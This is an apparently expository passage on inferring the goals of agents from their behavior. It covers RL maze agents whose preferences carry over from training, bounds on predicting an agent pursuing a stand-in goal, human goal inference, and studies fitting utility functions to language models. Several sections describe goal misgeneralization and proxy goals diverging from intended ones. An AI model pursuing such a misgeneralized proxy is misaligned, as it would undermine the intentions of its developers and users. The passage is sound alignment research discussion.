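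Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 programs to reach objects in mazes. Some learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and others learned to reach one object and then a different one in a second stage of training. Brown and Young then tested each program 100 times on every one of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, placing both objects in a maze. The objects included colors and shapes that were absent from all the programs' training.

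The training did not require these choices to be consistent. To check whether they were, Brown and Young assumed that the programs chose as Boltzmann-rational agents do, and gave each object a score to represent its value. Under this rule, a program that picks A over B 73 percent of the time, and B over C equally often, must pick A over C about 88 percent of the time. A program with circular preferences would break the rule. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. They correctly predicted which object a program would reach more often in 89.73 percent of these remaining pairs, compared with the half expected from guessing.

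The programs' preferences also depended systematically on their past. Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage of training, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably. Brown and Young built a simple model of how a few hidden variables change during training, and it predicted the preferences well from the training history alone, including for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. History can still be used as evidence about a system's goals by someone who denies that it *determines* them.

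But a rule learned from one set of programs may not hold for another. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than color. Langosco and colleagues had trained a program to reach a yellow line. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so an observer whose prior favored shape would have been wrong about that program.

### How far past behavior limits new behavior

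Sometimes nobody can test the agent in the new situation in advance. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what an observer can still predict. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility according to some internal model of the world, and that this model is accurate about the effects of each action in the old environment. The observer knows the utility function and has seen those effects, but doesn't know what the agent's model implies about anything else.

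In their example, a medical program chooses between two treatments. Two patients in five have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 cures both of these, and treatment 0 cures only one. Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that gives them good blood pressure. The observer has never seen the other three patients in that condition, so the program's model could imply anything about them. If it implies that treatment 1 would cure all three and treatment 0 none, the advantage of treatment 1 is

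(2/5 + 3/5) − 1/5 = 0.8.

If it implies the reverse, the advantage is

2/5 − (1/5 + 3/5) = −0.4.

Both models fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer can't tell which treatment the program will choose. The past behavior does narrow the range of possible values for the advantage, which could otherwise be anything from −1 to 1.

More generally, as long as the treatments don't affect blood pressure, the observer can be certain that the program will reject treatment 0 if and only if

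C₁ − C₀ > 1 − G.

G is the share of patients who already had good blood pressure. C₁ and C₀ are the shares of all patients who both had good blood pressure and were cured by treatment 1 and treatment 0, respectively. In the example, 0.2 is less than 0.6, so the test fails. Old behavior reveals more when the old environment resembled the new one more often. Suppose nine patients in ten had good blood pressure, and treatment 1 cured 80 percent of them while treatment 0 cured 20 percent. The left side would be 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54 and the right side 0.1, so the observer could safely predict the choice.

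Watching an agent in several environments narrows the range of goals that fit its behavior, just as it narrows the range of rewards an observer could infer. If the agent learns that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, no past behavior rules out any choice it might make.

So far the observer has known the program's goal but been uncertain about its beliefs. Bellot and colleagues also consider a program that pursues a stand-in for health. If the stand-in counts a cured patient as a success at least 90 percent of the time, the advantage of treatment 1 must lie between −0.64 and 0.82. This range allows for the stand-in and health to diverge in the new environment, as moving right and reaching the coin did. If the observer doesn't know how the stand-in relates to health, the range is again −1 to 1.

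These limits are worst cases because they allow for every model that fits the behavior, however contrived. An observer with a prior over models could make sharper predictions but would sometimes be wrong. Some beliefs are especially hard to infer from behavior. Bellot and colleagues prove that behavior in one environment can never show that an agent thinks a patient would have fared differently as a member of another group, because the belief that there would be no difference always fits the same behavior.

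### What people see in a moving dot

Armstrong and Mindermann inferred from people's broad agreement that they share priors about goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, had already tried to identify some of these priors. They showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a grid toward one of three marked places, A, B and C. The dot stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each place was to be its goal. In some animations, a wall had a gap. When the dot went around the wall even though the gap was a shortcut to B, viewers rated B a less likely goal than when the wall was solid.

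Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with models that apply Bayes' rule to the path. Each model assumes that the dot tends to take efficient routes but makes mistakes. The models differ in the goals their priors allow: a single fixed place, a goal that can change along the way, or a final goal with possible stops before it. A simpler alternative uses only the dot's last move.

In another experiment, people saw a whole path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In a further experiment, 23 people saw the same dot take up to four paths and predicted its route from a new starting place. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings.

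| Model | Goal partway through | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Stops on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-move rule does nearly as well as the best model in the first column, because in most animations the last move points the same way as the whole path. The rule fails when the two directions differ. When the dot had gone around a wall with a gap and its latest moves fit A and B equally well, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule predicted about equal ratings.

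Baker and colleagues note that infinitely many goals fit any path, since a goal can include enough intermediate stops to match the path exactly. People watching a moving dot inferred a stop when it made a long detour, and did so more confidently when it passed through the same point from several starting places. They didn't add stops just to match the path more closely.

This is good evidence that people bring similar assumptions to such scenes, although averaging the ratings hides disagreements between individuals. The assumptions also appear early: Liu and Spelke (2016) cite findings that by the age of five, children explain people's actions by supposing that they were planned to get the most benefit. But no single prior did best in every task that Baker and colleagues used. They also told viewers that the dots were intelligent aliens, and in the first two tasks they marked the possible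 goals, so the experiments couldn't test whether people agree about which things are agents or which goals to consider.

Agreement also doesn't show that a prior is true. The dots had no goals, so the viewers could have agreed perfectly and all been wrong, except about what the experimenters had in mind. People everywhere also share the illusion that the moon is larger near the horizon, because their visual systems work alike. Shared priors about other people deserve more trust, because other people resemble the observer and their behavior regularly tests the observer's expectations.

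### Utility functions for language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals in 23 language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and made the models choose between pairs of them. They then gave each outcome x a utility that varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), so that

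P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Such a fit can fail because the formula has only 1,000 numbers to account for choices between 124,750 pairs of outcomes. If a model chose by flipping coins, the fitted utilities would predict only about half of any new choices, and a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle of preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles less than 1 percent of the time in the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fit steadily more accurately as model size increased.

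Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcomes. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fit, with a range of 88.9 to 100 percent across the 28 fits. This result is evidence about the models because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance. If they had counted "x when the alternative is y" as a separate outcome, as in Broome's recipe, they could have fitted utilities to any set of choices.

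The critics mostly accept that the choices are regular but question what the regularity means. One difficulty is that models sometimes respond to the order of the options. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, since GPT-4o always chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. They averaged the answers over both orders, which made the utilities more predictive. Their interpretation is plausible, but it is an assumption about the planner.

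Forcing a choice may also create preferences. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) also found that GPT-4o favored some countries when it had to answer on a four-point scale with no middle, but it consistently valued lives equally when the scale had a neutral point. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences, and between 48.2 and 100 percent of the answers were neutral. A utility function can represent indifference by giving two outcomes the same number. But "depends" may mean that the model has no ranking, in which case a forced choice mainly shows how it breaks ties.

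A fit can also fail when the questions ask for amounts instead of choices. If someone values one offer at $50 and another at $30, they should want $20 in compensation for taking the worse one. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility function in dollars can reproduce language models' numerical judgments, and reports that the judgments are inconsistent. The models were estimating people's preferences from written descriptions, so the result counts more against relying on those estimates than against the models having preferences of their own.

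Zhou and Ackerman raise the most serious doubt. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the model's entry won. Each comparison paired an entry written for an outcome the model had ranked high with one written for an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of language models judged the two entries without knowing which was which. The entries for preferred outcomes won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

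The models could have done better, since telling them how important it was to perform well produced the better entry 76.8 percent of the time. Entries that would fund something harmful won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no stated cause, so the models also responded to some consequences. But they may not have believed in the sponsor, or they may have tried equally hard for any acceptable cause.

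The original choices fit two hypotheses equally well: that the model wants these outcomes, and that it answers questions about outcomes consistently. The writing tasks favor the second, but some evidence supports the first. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time. But these are still questions about preferences, so they are closer to the original test than essay writing is. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out another comparison, between preferences inferred from choice tests and those inferred from strategic games. It estimates the models' decision errors along with their preferences.

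### Rivals that agree everywhere

No behavioral experiment can separate two ascriptions that imply the same policy, because both predict the same result in every test. Asking the system doesn't help, because its answers are behavior too. If a person who likes cake and an anti-rational person who hates it share a policy, they give the same answers to every questionnaire.

Observers can easily put rivals in this class too soon, because failing to think of a test doesn't show that none exists. For example, "keep moving right" and "reach the wall" might have seemed to be two names for one goal before anyone thought of the permeable wall.

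If rival goal ascriptions really do share a whole policy, defenders of observer-relativity hold that there is nothing more to know about the system. Lewis would say the same once the physical facts and charity had picked out one interpretation. Observers who rely on priors instead keep the odds they started with.

Realists think more evidence may be available. Suppose someone replaces a thermostat's sensor with an accurate one. If the thermostat was set to 22 and its old sensor read two degrees high, the room will now settle near 22. If it was set to 20 and the old sensor was accurate, nothing will change. No one could predict this difference from the original policy, because the experiment changes the system instead of its surroundings.

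Doing the same is harder with a system whose parts have no labels. Mazeika and colleagues could predict the fitted utilities from the internal activity of large models. This shows that the activity carries information about the utilities, but not that the choices depend on it. A stronger test would be to alter the activity and check whether the choices change to match. Even then, someone would have to label the altered part, and the critic in CoinRun shows that a part that looks like a reward may not control what the system does.

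For those who think a system's history fixes its goals, the evidence may be in records. If two identical thermostats differ only in what their makers intended, a letter from the factory could show which goal each one has, while a physical examination could not. With trained programs, researchers can also vary the history. They can retrain a program with the coin in a different place and see whether it still learns to run to the right, but they can't rerun the frog's evolution with lead pellets instead of flies.
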